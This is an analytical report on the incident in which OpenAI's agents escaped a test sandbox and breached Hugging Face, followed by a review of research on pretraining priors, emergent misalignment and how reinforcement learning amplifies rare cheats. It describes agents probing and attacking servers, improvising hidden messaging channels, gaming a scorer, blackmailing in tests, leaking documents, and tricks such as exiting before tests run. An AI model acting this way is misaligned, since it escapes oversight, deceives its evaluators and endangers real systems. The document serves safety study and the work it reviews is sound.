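Some people think the recent incidents have little to do with exploration. They offer two other explanations for why OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. One is that OpenAI built a weak sandbox and ran the agents without the usual safeguards. The other is that the agents did what their training had rewarded. If either explanation is complete, developers can prevent such accidents with ordinary engineering, and how a pretrained agent explores hardly matters.

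### The security diagnosis

*Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026) recounts several of OpenAI's many security mistakes. In late May, an internal team saw an agent posting messages for other agents on a shared server and did nothing. When the agents' traffic crashed the server in early July, OpenAI rebuilt it without fixing an operating-system flaw that had been public for weeks. OpenAI's technical report adds that a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27 and responders traced the activity to agents in a cybersecurity test, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. OpenAI had also given the agents shared credentials for the server, so they could leave each other messages without breaking into anything.

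OpenAI had switched off some safeguards because the test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can turn security flaws into working attacks, and a model that refuses to attack would get a misleadingly low score. In Foreign Policy's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier pointed out that the models were running without the filters meant to prevent such attacks. OpenAI also did not apply its monitoring of models' written reasoning to these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

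Many security specialists concluded that the failure was human. Experts quoted in Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026) blamed preventable weaknesses in the test environments. One of them, Ram Varadarajan of the security company Acalvio, said that when safety testing depends entirely on the environment staying secure, "the environment itself becomes the vulnerability, not the model." A WeLiveSecurity commentator thought it inappropriate to blame a rogue agent when a human had failed to control the agents. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends familiar precautions, such as isolating whatever runs code and granting as few permissions as possible, and describes only the attacker's speed and autonomy as new.

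The reply to this view is that a sandbox's weaknesses matter only because an agent tries to get around its restrictions. On May 8, during training, an agent was given a spreadsheet to complete using online files it couldn't reach. It tried to get internet access by attacking the server that supplied its software, but failed. The task was office work, so an instruction to hack cannot explain the attempt. An agent that reported the missing files and stopped would have been safe in the same sandbox.

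Whether a sandbox is good enough also depends on the model inside it. Rafe Pilling of the security firm Sophos told IT Brew that the protections were "insufficient for the model," which implies that they might have been sufficient for another. OpenAI had tested the sandbox, but the agents found previously unknown flaws in the software service connected to it. The Stack observed that, by OpenAI's account, the design of the sandboxes was not the problem.

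*AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) describes another case, a cybersecurity challenge that the UK government's AI Security Institute ran 122 times with several models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet without escaping their sandbox. One agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. The sandbox worked as its builders intended, and Bhushan concludes that the agents could do more than they had authority to do.

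That rules out a broken sandbox as the explanation. Excessive permissions could still explain the harm, but agents took no such action in the other 112 runs, presumably with much the same access. Permissions made the harm possible, but whether it happened depended on what the agents tried.

Containment is more likely to fail when more agents try to escape, so security engineers have reason to reduce the number of attempts, even though containment is easier to inspect than an agent's tendencies. Suppose 1,000 agents each try to get out, with an independent one-in-1,000 chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. If only 500 try, it is about 39%. A single success can then make the other attempts much easier, because the agent that got out can leave instructions for the rest. OpenAI's agents shared their methods this way.

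### The reward diagnosis

In NYU Tandon's *What Went Wrong*, Justin Cappos, a professor at the school, explained the incident by saying that models will pursue an assigned goal by any available means unless their developers train them otherwise. Alan Woodward, a visiting professor, gave a similar reason for caution about the word "rogue," telling Scientific American that the agent was not "running amok." Infosecurity Magazine's *The Next AI Safety Challenge Isn't Intelligence, it's Authority* also argues that the models pursued the objectives they had been given, but it says the remedy lies in the controls around them.

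OpenAI's findings support part of this diagnosis. OpenAI called cheating, specifically searching for solutions online, "a primary driver" of the incident. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarizes an outside investigation by the research organizations METR and Redwood Research. The investigators found that the agents had a method of cheating on every ExploitGym task within four hours. The agents then spent days trying to make the scorer accept their cheats.

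This incident is reward hacking, which Amodei and colleagues classified as a separate problem from safe exploration.

But in the July test, the attack on Hugging Face did not improve the scores of most of the agents, because they already had the answer they needed and OpenAI's version of the test did not check how they had found it. These agents had read public documents about the test and believed that the scorer would also make this check. They were guessing how they would be scored and acting on the guess, which is a form of in-context exploration.

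The view that rewards are at fault is more convincing as an explanation of earlier training. In one training task, an agent had to give a social media post a particular update time, but the interface had no setting for it. The agent searched its environment, found a way to take full control of its machine, changed the time, and received a positive reward. OpenAI says such rewards can reinforce this kind of behavior.

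In this case, though, the agent had to find the strategy before training could reward it. If a harmful shortcut has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in each rollout, it has about a 1% chance of appearing at all in 10,000 rollouts, and training can't reinforce it until it appears.

Generalization complicates this reply. OpenAI trains some agents to work together through an approved messaging tool, and it believes this training led other agents to improvise their own channels. Training can reward a harmful act directly only after an agent first attempts it, but if OpenAI is right, rewards for permitted cooperation made the first attempt at forbidden cooperation more likely.

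### A test for any case

Three questions help to separate these explanations:

1. Did an agent first try the harmful act without knowing whether it would work?
2. Did training then reward that attempt, or others like it?
3. Did the act become more frequent afterward?

An unintended harm that came from an uncertain attempt was an exploration accident, whatever the answers to the other questions. The answers about reward and frequency show whether training turned the attempt into a habit, and so whether exploration during training contributed to later harm.

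| Uncertain attempt? | Rewarded in training? | More frequent afterward? | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Exploration found the act and reward made it common |
| Yes | No | No | One trial did the harm, and containment determined how much |
| No | Yes | Yes | Reward strengthened a habit the agent already had |
| No | No | No | The agent already had the habit, or followed an instruction |

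The agents' improvised messaging did involve uncertainty. On May 12, an agent in training was missing a file and considered leaving a note to ask whether anyone had found it. It wrote "but likely no" in its reasoning, but left the note anyway.

OpenAI says that training reinforced the use of improvised channels, which means that reward encouraged the behavior in general, though not necessarily that note. Whether such behavior became more frequent depends on what one counts. In a training run that contributed to the main model in the incident, the overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed roughly constant, but the rate of more serious communication, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. Attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems also became more common during one such run.

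A rising rate of probing only suggests that reward is the cause, because agents may also probe more as they become more skilled or their tasks get harder. A better test would train two copies of the same model on the same tasks and withhold reward from one copy whenever it probed its surroundings. If only the copy that kept its reward probed more over time, reward would be the likely cause. OpenAI reports no such comparison in its account of the incident, and says only that reinforcement "may have contributed" to what the model did later.

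Considered alone, the July break-in fits the row for a single harmful trial. The agents were trying things that might not work, but this was a test, so success did not feed back into training. Training may, however, have reinforced the habits they brought to the test, since OpenAI had trained the main model while agents were already using the improvised channels.

The incidents in which Anthropic's models reached real systems during security tests look more like plain security failures. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the model treated its environment as isolated and the real systems as part of its exercise. Its attacks were not certain to work, but the test called for attacks of that kind. The same behavior would have done no harm in a correctly configured environment.

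### What each diagnosis recommends

The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* describes two approaches in AI safety research that correspond to these diagnoses. One is to try to make a system reliably pursue what its developers intend, and the other is to rely on external control and security.

If weak containment is at fault, the remedy lies outside the model. SC Media's *AI agents need boundaries they can't override* recommends giving each agent credentials only for its task, checking its actions against explicit permissions, and requiring further authorization for consequential steps such as payments. OpenAI is adding two separate layers of network isolation for risky work, so that a single failure doesn't let an agent out. These measures can work whatever the agent is trying to do, but they don't change how it tends to behave, and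 it may behave the same way on a customer's computer.

If rewards are at fault, the remedy is better scoring. OpenAI is expanding its use of graders that assess how an agent completed a task as well as whether it did. These graders reward the agent for recognizing a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. They can keep a harmful act from becoming a habit, but they score the act only after the agent has tried it. It is also hard to decide which shortcuts to penalize because, as OpenAI points out, developers often want agents to find them.

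If exploration during training is a cause, developers also need to act after the first harmful attempt and before the behavior spreads. They can look for rare harmful attempts, withhold reward from them, and stop the run if such attempts become more frequent. OpenAI plans to set thresholds for intervening during reinforcement learning, based on how severe the misbehavior is.

All three approaches need monitoring. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that containment depends on detecting a loss of control, and that the ability to do so has not kept up with AI's capabilities. If a monitor catches an agent probing a server, security staff can cut off the agent's access and the training team can refuse to reward the rollout. OpenAI now requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever it trains or tests tool-using models at least as capable as GPT-5.6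 Sol, one of the two models involved in the break-in.

Monitoring costs money and can delay research, and Cappos said competition gives companies little incentive to impose safety controls voluntarily. *Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire*, in The New Indian Express, makes a similar argument. It finds both the "went rogue" and the "did what they were rewarded for" explanations too limited, and asks why a developer was running so many capable agents in an environment that couldn't contain them.

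The diagnoses also agree that developers should find and fix impossible tasks. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 had not been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board. An unsolved task was nearly 50 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. SC Media advises companies to test what an agent does when something blocks its task, before giving it access to real systems.

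Stricter containment can make this problem worse. The agents that tried the server in May were missing files they couldn't download, and OpenAI found that probing was especially common when expected tools or internet access were unavailable. A developer that cuts off internet access without checking which tasks depend on it will make more tasks impossible and probably cause more attempts to get out.

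## Whether the pretrained model is a safe starting policy

An agent's first response to an impossible task or a missing tool depends on the policy it started training with. That policy is usually a model that developers have already fine-tuned on examples of helpful conversations, tool use and refusals, although people who call it "the pretrained model" may mean the base model.

The base model still matters because the fine-tuning examples cover only some situations. In the rest, the fine-tuned model may rely on what it learned in pretraining. Many published tests were run on finished products that had already been through reinforcement learning, so they give only indirect evidence about the policy that reinforcement learning starts from.

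### What a model learns by imitating text

A careful system administrator who doesn't know whether anyone has backed up a folder will check before deleting it. A model trained only on that administrator's work might pick up the habit. Real pretraining data come from millions of people who wrote manuals, thrillers, beginners' questions and working attack code, and a model that predicts all of this well must be able to continue each kind of text in its own style. It learns a mixture of authors, and the context determines which of them it imitates:

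**P(action | context) = Σ P(author type | context) × P(action | author type, context)**

Suppose that 99% of the relevant text is by careful professionals and 1% comes from thrillers about disobedient machines. An email announcing that an AI system will be shut down tonight might be 50 times as likely to appear in the thrillers as in the professionals' text. Given that email, the probability that the text comes from a thriller rises from 1% to about a third. So even a small amount of harmful text can have a large effect in the few situations that resemble it.

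Something like this may explain why Anthropic's Claude 4 models blackmailed engineers in fictional tests. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered whether training had accidentally encouraged the behavior, but they now mainly blame gaps in safety training, which consisted almost entirely of conversations without tools. They think that in agent scenarios the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and acted as it predicted an AI in such a story would. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, which suggests that fine-tuning had tied good behavior partly to the Claude character. The tests used fine-tuned models, so the base model's role is an inference.

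Human text also contains few complete records of someone working with live tools. A tutorial may give the command for deleting a folder without mentioning that its author first looked inside the folder or knew the machine was disposable. A model trained on such text could learn to run the command without learning to check that it is safe.

### Changing the text about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested in *Alignment Pretraining* whether stories and articles about AI affect a base model. They trained versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters, each on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words), and varied only the text about AI. For one version they removed most of this text, which meant discarding about 9% of the pretraining data. For two others they kept it and added synthetic documents, equal to about 1% of the data, in which AI systems made harmful choices for one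 version and good choices for the other.

The researchers then described a situation to each base model and offered it two actions, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving a developer or avoiding shutdown. They had based the synthetic documents on one set of questions drawn from articles, and held out a second set drawn from textbooks. The table shows how often each base model chose the misaligned action.

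| Text about AI in the training data | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

Choosing at random would give 50%, so the 45% doesn't mean a base model would misbehave in nearly half of real situations. The differences between versions are more informative. Removing text about AI helped, and adding good examples helped much more, including on questions the researchers had written no documents for. Adding bad examples had a small effect on the first set of questions and none on the second.

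Tice and colleagues note that many of the good examples describe an AI that considers a harmful action and rejects it, whereas the model trained on filtered data had read little or nothing about AI systems in dangerous situations. Removing text about destructive commands to make agents safer would create the same problem, because an agent that has never read about a deleted database has less reason to avoid deleting one.

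Filtering works better when the aim is to keep a model ignorant. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that models trained without text on dual-use biology, which could also help someone make a weapon, still lacked that knowledge after up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning intended to restore it. But an agent at a command line needs some dangerous knowledge, such as the delete command, for ordinary work.

A less drastic method is to label harmful text. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) used language models to sort pretraining data into five levels of risk, and kept the higher of two scores to miss as little harmful text as possible. According to *DETER* (2026), work by Korbak and colleagues found that building human preferences into pretraining can be more effective than adding them later by fine-tuning. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes cruder filters that remove sexual content and personal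 data, and leaves filters for individual harms to future work.

### Whether a safer base model stays safer

Tice and colleagues gave all their base models the same fine-tuning, first on example conversations and then on pairs of better and worse answers. With standing instructions to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, against 34% for the one trained on ordinary web text. The safer prior therefore persisted in a model that is something like a starting policy. Surprisingly, the model trained on extra stories about misaligned AI also did better after fine-tuning than the web-text model.

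Those fine-tuned models were too weak to use tools. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, ran a version of the experiment on models closer to current agents. The researchers started with a base model about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini. They trained one copy on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about aligned AI, another on the same number about misaligned AI, and a third on neither. They then trained all three on mathematics, coding and reasoning, with some reinforcement learning but no safety training.

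The three models still ranked in the expected order on the original two-option questions, though the gaps were smaller. On tests of agents, their average scores did not differ significantly, so a safer base model gave no measurable advantage. These tests included chances to break rules secretly and coding tasks that a model could pass only by cheating.

Kutasov and colleagues had better results with Anthropic's models. They wrote documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and stories about AI systems behaving well, then trained a base model on them before ordinary fine-tuning. The blackmail rate in their test fell from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment with a smaller model, the benefit of such documents lasted through reinforcement learning. But this reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behavior, while OpenAI's rewarded correct answers. That could explain much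 of the difference in results, although the documents and models also differed.

A small amount of contrary training can undo a safer prior, at least in an artificial task. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) had models assign crews to trading ships, either by following a charter of fairness rules or by picking the cheapest crew. They trained a base model on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow the charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments where both methods gave the same answer. When the methods later gave different answers, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. After the researchers repeated the fine-tuning with 164 of the examples (2%) changed to favor the cheapest crew, the model followed the charter 13% of the time.

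In conversation, the two fine-tuned models showed about equal knowledge of the charter and endorsed it at similar rates, so a developer who relied on chat tests would have missed the change.

Other results are more encouraging about whether safe behavior from pretraining persists. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites a finding by Ji and colleagues that further fine-tuning quickly erases behavior learned in earlier fine-tuning, while behavior from pretraining is much more robust. Anthropic also found that training on documents about a model's intended principles before alignment fine-tuning worked better than the fine-tuning alone at every amount of data tested, from 1,250 to 80,000 examples. Safer pretraining seems to help most when later training encourages the same behavior. However, the robustness that Ji and colleagues found should also preserve bad habits from pretraining.

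### Characters already in the model

Emergent misalignment, in which training on something narrow produces broad bad behavior, gives a different view of what the prior contains. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes how Betley and colleagues discovered it by fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Wang and colleagues produced the same effect with bad advice. After training on incorrect car maintenance instructions, GPT-4o suggested a bank robbery when asked for quick ways to make money.

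To find out why, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into simpler patterns called features. They built it from the model's activity on pretraining text, looked for features that became more active after the bad training, and then strengthened or weakened those features. The most influential one, which they called the "toxic persona," is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the badly trained versions behave better.

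Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learned to represent malicious characters in pretraining. Training on insecure code strengthens whatever makes such code more likely, including the representation of a malicious character, so the model also shows that character's other habits.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) investigates what kind of text these features might come from. The researchers found similar features in four open models and checked which of a million web documents activated them most. Many of the top documents were about villains, domination or harmful acts, and they often came from blogs and fan pages. The models' training data are secret, so the researchers searched a substitute collection. A match also does not prove that such text created a feature.

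When Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned the models on the human-written documents, coherent misaligned answers remained rare. Fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that another model wrote from the same documents had more effect, with a misalignment rate of up to 10.8%. One interpretation they offer is that the pairs connected a character from pretraining to the role of assistant, without teaching the model anything new about villains.

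These studies concern models that developers had already fine-tuned, and their evidence about the prior is limited. They suggest that the models contain a harmful character that a short course of bad training can bring out, but they don't show that a starting policy often behaves like that character unprompted. After harmless fine-tuning in medicine, law or security, each of Vetter and colleagues' models gave at most one misaligned answer in a set of 240.

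The effect also varies between models. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reproduces it in GPT-4o but cites an earlier test that found no effect in Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. Some of the variation may come from the prior, since *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) found that a model's internal activity before bad training partly predicted how well it would answer a question afterward.

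A misaligned model's good behavior is just as easy to recover. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a misaligned GPT-4o on about 120 examples of secure code, and its misalignment score fell to 0.1%. Fine-tuning on correct health advice worked almost as well. In one of the models that Vetter and colleagues studied, strengthening a feature linked to safety warnings cut misaligned answers from 20.7% to 2.5%.

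Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward bad answers from two versions of OpenAI's o3-mini, one with safety training and one without. The version without safety training became considerably more misaligned than the other. They saw no such difference between versions of GPT-4o fine-tuned on a fixed set of bad examples. Their explanation is that the starting policy matters more in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own attempts.

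Safer pretraining text has not prevented emergent misalignment so far, including in experiments by Tice and colleagues. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) used synthetic documents to teach a model that reward hacking is compatible with good behavior. The model adopted the belief, but this did not protect it from becoming worse in other ways when it learned to hack. Presenting hacking as acceptable in the training prompts did protect it.

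### What fine-tuned models do with tools

Fine-tuned models refuse many harmful requests. In tests for *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b gave no harmful answers to plain requests, but it answered harmfully 8.1% of the time when the same kind of requests were rewritten as math problems. In fictional scenarios where the model worked as an agent, it never resorted to blackmail but took some harmful action in 2.4% of samples. The researchers ran these tests before training the model further with reinforcement learning, so the results describe a starting policy, but the model was already a finished product.

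They also made three new starting policies by training copies of the model to have a particular character. All three gave harmful answers to at most 1.4% of the disguised requests, a lower rate than the original's. But the training made two of the three more likely than the original to take harmful actions as agents, which they did in 9.6% and 6.5% of samples. In some cases they forwarded confidential documents to an outside address, where the original had declined.

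Even harmless examples of tool use can have this effect. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on artificial records of an agent using tools. The original model leaked confidential information in 4.6% of the test scenarios. After training on records written to be harmless, it did so in 15.5%. Training on records of bad behavior raised the rate to about 24%, and removing the harmful actions from those records first did not lower it. Blackmail stayed below 3%, and a separate test found no scheming. Developers often fine-tune models on examples of tool use just before reinforcement learning, so the increase in leaks is a reason to test the starting policy again after that step.

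*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) gives evidence for both sides. Its researchers tested four safety-trained models on 144 tasks with simulated tools and well-meaning users. The models acted unsafely from the start, although the researchers had expected this only after training them to be more helpful. The researchers then gave the models more safety training, this time on agent tasks, and the models kept 84% of the improvement after being trained for helpfulness. So a starting policy's safety can last, at least through helpfulness training, once developers have trained for it on agent tasks.

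Anthropic's experience supports the same conclusion. Kutasov and colleagues first fine-tuned Claude on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to misbehave in scenarios like those in the test, which reduced misbehavior only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included good reasons for declining, the rate fell to about 3%. Adding tool descriptions to ordinary safety conversations also helped, even though the model didn't need the tools.

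There is less evidence about whether models hesitate before running destructive commands. The models that did steadily better on Anthropic's test of destructive actions were finished models, so the improvement may have come from reinforcement learning. Finished models also still misbehave in other ways. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes cases in which leading models sabotaged code or assisted fraud.

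### Why a low average is not enough

A starting policy can have a very low average rate of harm and still be dangerous in particular situations. Suppose an agent acts destructively 10% of the time when it finds an administrator's password beside a blocked task, and at no other time. If one action in 100,000 occurs in that situation, an average of one action in a million is destructive. A test of 100,000 typical actions would probably find no destructive acts. Over a billion actions, the agent would be in that situation about 10,000 times and act destructively about 1,000 times.

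This unevenness matters more in reinforcement learning, because developers have an agent attempt the same task many times. If one training environment contains both the password and the blocked task, the rate that applies there is 10%, and reward may raise it further.

A person who made one serious mistake per million commands might finish a career without an accident. Other people would make different mistakes, which their colleagues could learn from. Copies of a model share the same weakness and may all face the same situation on the same day.

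Small tests can't rule out failure rates that matter at this scale. If a model gives no misaligned answers in 240 independent trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, using a 95% confidence limit. A million rollouts at that rate would include about 12,000 bad ones. A tester would need about three million trials with no failures to show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million.

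### What a good measurement would need

A useful study would test the exact model that reinforcement learning starts from, its base model, and the same model after training, all with the same tasks and tools. Base models often can't follow the format a tool requires, so the study should count failed commands separately from safe choices. Otherwise a base model might look cautious only because it couldn't act.

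The tasks should use working tools in a sandbox and take many steps, since chat tests missed the changes that Baines and colleagues found. They should include missing files, exposed passwords and goals that the agent can't reach by permitted means, as well as routine work. Varying the agent's name and standing instructions would also help, given how much a change of name affected Claude Sonnet 4.

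Some test prompts should resemble the model's fine-tuning data. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that common remedies can hide bad behavior until a prompt contains the right cue. In its tests, GPT-4o trained partly on insecure code gave more misaligned answers to unrelated questions when a coding template was added to them.

Random sampling alone would be too slow to find the rarest acts. Testers could search deliberately for situations that provoke these acts, measure the rate in each, and estimate how often each situation arises in training. They might be able to use the model's internal features to decide where to look. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, although the model's misalignment score was still zero.

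Finally, the study should score the severity of each harmful act. It should also report the number of trials and the highest failure rate consistent with the results, so that readers can distinguish zero failures in 240 trials from zero failures in three million.

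## Whether reinforcement learning moves agents away from the prior

Reinforcement learning changes the probabilities of an agent's actions, so even an exact measurement of the starting policy describes the agent only before this training. For safety, which probabilities change matters more than the total amount of change, because one harmful act can go from very rare to routine while the rest of the agent's behavior stays nearly the same.

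### How one update amplifies a rare act

Developers usually train language model agents with policy-gradient methods. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) gives the standard update, which averages this quantity over many rollouts:

**(reward − baseline) × ∇ log P(rollout)**

The second factor is the direction in which to change the network's weights to make that rollout more probable. The baseline is roughly the agent's expected reward on that task, so training pushes a rollout's probability up only if its reward is higher than the baseline.

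Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) has the agent attempt the same task several times and uses the mean reward as a baseline. To calculate each attempt's advantage, GRPO subtracts this mean from the attempt's reward. The common version described in *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?* (2026) then divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek used GRPO for its reasoning model R1.

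Suppose an agent attempts a task 16 times. One rollout cheats and earns 1, and the other 15 try honestly, fail and earn 0.

- Mean reward: 1/16 = 0.0625
- Standard deviation: √(0.0625 × 0.9375) ≈ 0.24
- Advantage of the cheat: (1 − 0.0625)/0.24 ≈ 3.9
- Advantage of each honest attempt: (0 − 0.0625)/0.24 ≈ −0.26

The update pushes strongly toward the cheat and slightly away from each honest attempt. If eight of the 16 rollouts had succeeded, each success would have had an advantage of only 1, so a lone success gets nearly four times the push. The larger push helps when the lone success is an ingenious proof, but the calculation uses only the reward, so a cheat gets the same push. Some recipes, including the one in *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025), divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch of tasks instead. A lone success then gets a little under twice the push of a success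 on the half-solved task.

Repeated updates compound. For the simplest possible policy, with a single choice between cheating and not cheating and a step size of 1, a group with one cheat multiplies the odds of cheating by about 1.27. Fewer than 30 such groups would therefore raise the probability from one in 1,000 to one half. The first would take a while to arrive, because at one in 1,000 only about one group in 63 contains a cheat. By the time the probability has reached 10%, about four groups in five contain one. The cheating rate would therefore stay low for a long time and then rise quickly. Real networks have billions of weights and developers use much smaller steps, but the same feedback operates.

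Training can also reinforce harmful actions that did not contribute to the reward. *F-GRPO* (2026) describes a setup in which the reward depends only on whether the final result is correct, so every action in a rollout shares the same advantage. If an agent deletes someone else's files and then solves the task honestly, training reinforces both the deletion and the solution. Over many rollouts, training should discourage an action that doesn't affect success about as often as it reinforces it, but these effects have no chance to average out when the action has occurred only once or twice.

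### Tasks that no honest attempt solves

Reinforcement learning does little to make cheating more common on tasks where honest attempts usually succeed. If a group contains eight honest successes and one cheat, all nine have an advantage of about 0.88, so training strengthens the honest solutions along with the cheat. On a task with no honest solution, only cheats can have a positive advantage.

The agent learns nothing from an impossible task until a rollout finds a way to cheat. Before then, all 16 rollouts earn 0, so every advantage is 0, and many recipes discard the group. Liu and colleagues, for example, filter out groups in which every rollout fails or every rollout succeeds. An impossible task can therefore stay in the training set for a long time without affecting the agent.

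*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) shows that when every reward is 0 or 1, policy-gradient training under certain conditions converges to the policy closest to the starting one among those that always earn the reward. With no other limits on the policy, unrewarded rollouts disappear and rewarded ones keep their proportions to one another. The table applies this rule to a cheat with a starting probability of one in 100,000.

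| Honest success rate at the start | Share of rollouts that cheat after training |
|---|---|
| 30% | 0.003% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9% |
| 0 | 100% |

The cheat is equally rare at the start in all three cases. Its final rate depends on how often honest attempts succeed, so very hard tasks carry some of the same risk as impossible ones. These figures describe training that runs to completion, but a real run may stop earlier or never sample the cheat.

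A large training run will probably sample even a very rare behavior. A behavior with a probability of one in 100,000 should appear about 16 times in 1.6 million rollouts, and the chance that it never appears is about one in nine million. Runs of that size are ordinary. Liu and colleagues drew 4.39 million samples in 225 training steps with a model of only 1.5 billion parameters, enough for the same behavior to appear about 44 times on average. Their largest run drew about 20 million samples, enough for about 200 appearances.

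Training reinforces a cheat only if it earns reward. If the cheat is equally likely on every task but works on only 1% of them, 1.6 million rollouts would include an average of 0.16 rewarded cheats, and about 85% of training runs of that size would never find one. In practice, agents probably look for shortcuts more often when honest methods have failed, as they did in OpenAI's tests, which would make cheats more common on the tasks where they earn reward.

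Researchers can deliberately build tasks of this kind to get a model to cheat. *Shallow Beliefs* used 103 coding problems with tests altered so that a correct program would fail. A program could still pass by exiting before any test ran, or by recognizing the test inputs and returning the expected answers.

A less artificial case comes from *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), which trained a model to write programs in Dafny, a language whose software can prove that a program meets its specification. Before training, almost none of the model's attempts earned meaningful reward. Its average reward on held-out problems rose from 0.022 to a peak of 0.581 after 430 steps. The researchers caution that this average combines real solutions with attempts that exploit quirks of the prompt or alter the problem in ways that pass the anti-cheating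 checks. The increase shows that rewarded behavior went from rare to common, but a developer who saw only the average couldn't tell which behavior had become common.

### Evidence that training mostly reweights

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known case that reinforcement learning moves models only a little from the prior. It compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and visual problems, using pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the starting models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a starting model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

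In one training run by Yue and colleagues, the average success rate on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems the model could solve within 256 attempts fell. They had removed the KL penalty, so the penalty can't explain the result. On a set of competition problems, the starting model could solve nearly all the problems that the trained model could.

Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the starting models' success. The researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest grade-school problems that a model had solved at all. The starting model had solved 25 of these, and its reasoning was valid at least once on 24 of them.

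*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found the same pattern on a smaller scale. It took 29 problems that a model got wrong before training and right afterward, and sampled the original model 64 times on each. The original model solved all 29, with a single-sample success rate of 23.5%, so training had made existing behavior more reliable.

In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) extended the comparison to 20 released models whose starting points already wrote out long reasoning before answering. Yang counted a problem as newly solvable only if the starting model had finished eight attempts and got all of them wrong, then subtracted the problems on which the reverse had happened. After this subtraction, newly solvable problems added at most 2.1 percentage points to the score on any of four sets of physics and mathematics problems. The rest of the gain came from models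 finishing within the length limit and answering correctly more often when they finished.

A check at the level of individual steps gave a similar result. For 26 physics problems that a trained model got right more often than the starting model, a language model identified the step that accounted for the improvement. In every case, that step also appeared in the starting model's attempts. In 17 of the 26, the starting model had stated the step in its wrong attempts but failed to carry it through.

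*RL's Razor* reaches a related conclusion by comparing reinforcement learning with ordinary fine-tuning on examples. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot model to pick up a can. The reward was success or failure, with no KL penalty. At equal performance on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning kept more of their earlier skills.

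Unlike fine-tuning, reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts, and on failures as well as successes. The researchers tested methods with each combination of these features and found that learning from its own attempts explains why reinforcement learning moves the model less. A method that used only the model's successes moved it about as little as GRPO did, while one that used other models' failures moved it about as far as fine-tuning. A model that samples from its own policy can reinforce only what it already does with some probability.

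These findings are reassuring about unrelated skills, but less so about conduct. The tests of earlier skills covered areas such as general knowledge, common sense and programming, so they would not have detected a new willingness to bypass restrictions. The language models were also small, and the researchers say the pattern at the scale of leading models is unknown. Yue and colleagues did not test agents that act over many turns, and they suggest that such interaction might produce new behavior.

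Training can even remove rare acts. Yang cites work by Zhou that traces the lost coverage to hard problems whose few successes go missing from small groups of sampled attempts. *BroRL* gives a mathematical reason for the loss. When a batch earns more reward than penalty, the update slightly lowers the scores of unsampled options, including correct ones. On tasks that honest attempts usually solve, this should make unsampled cheats even rarer.

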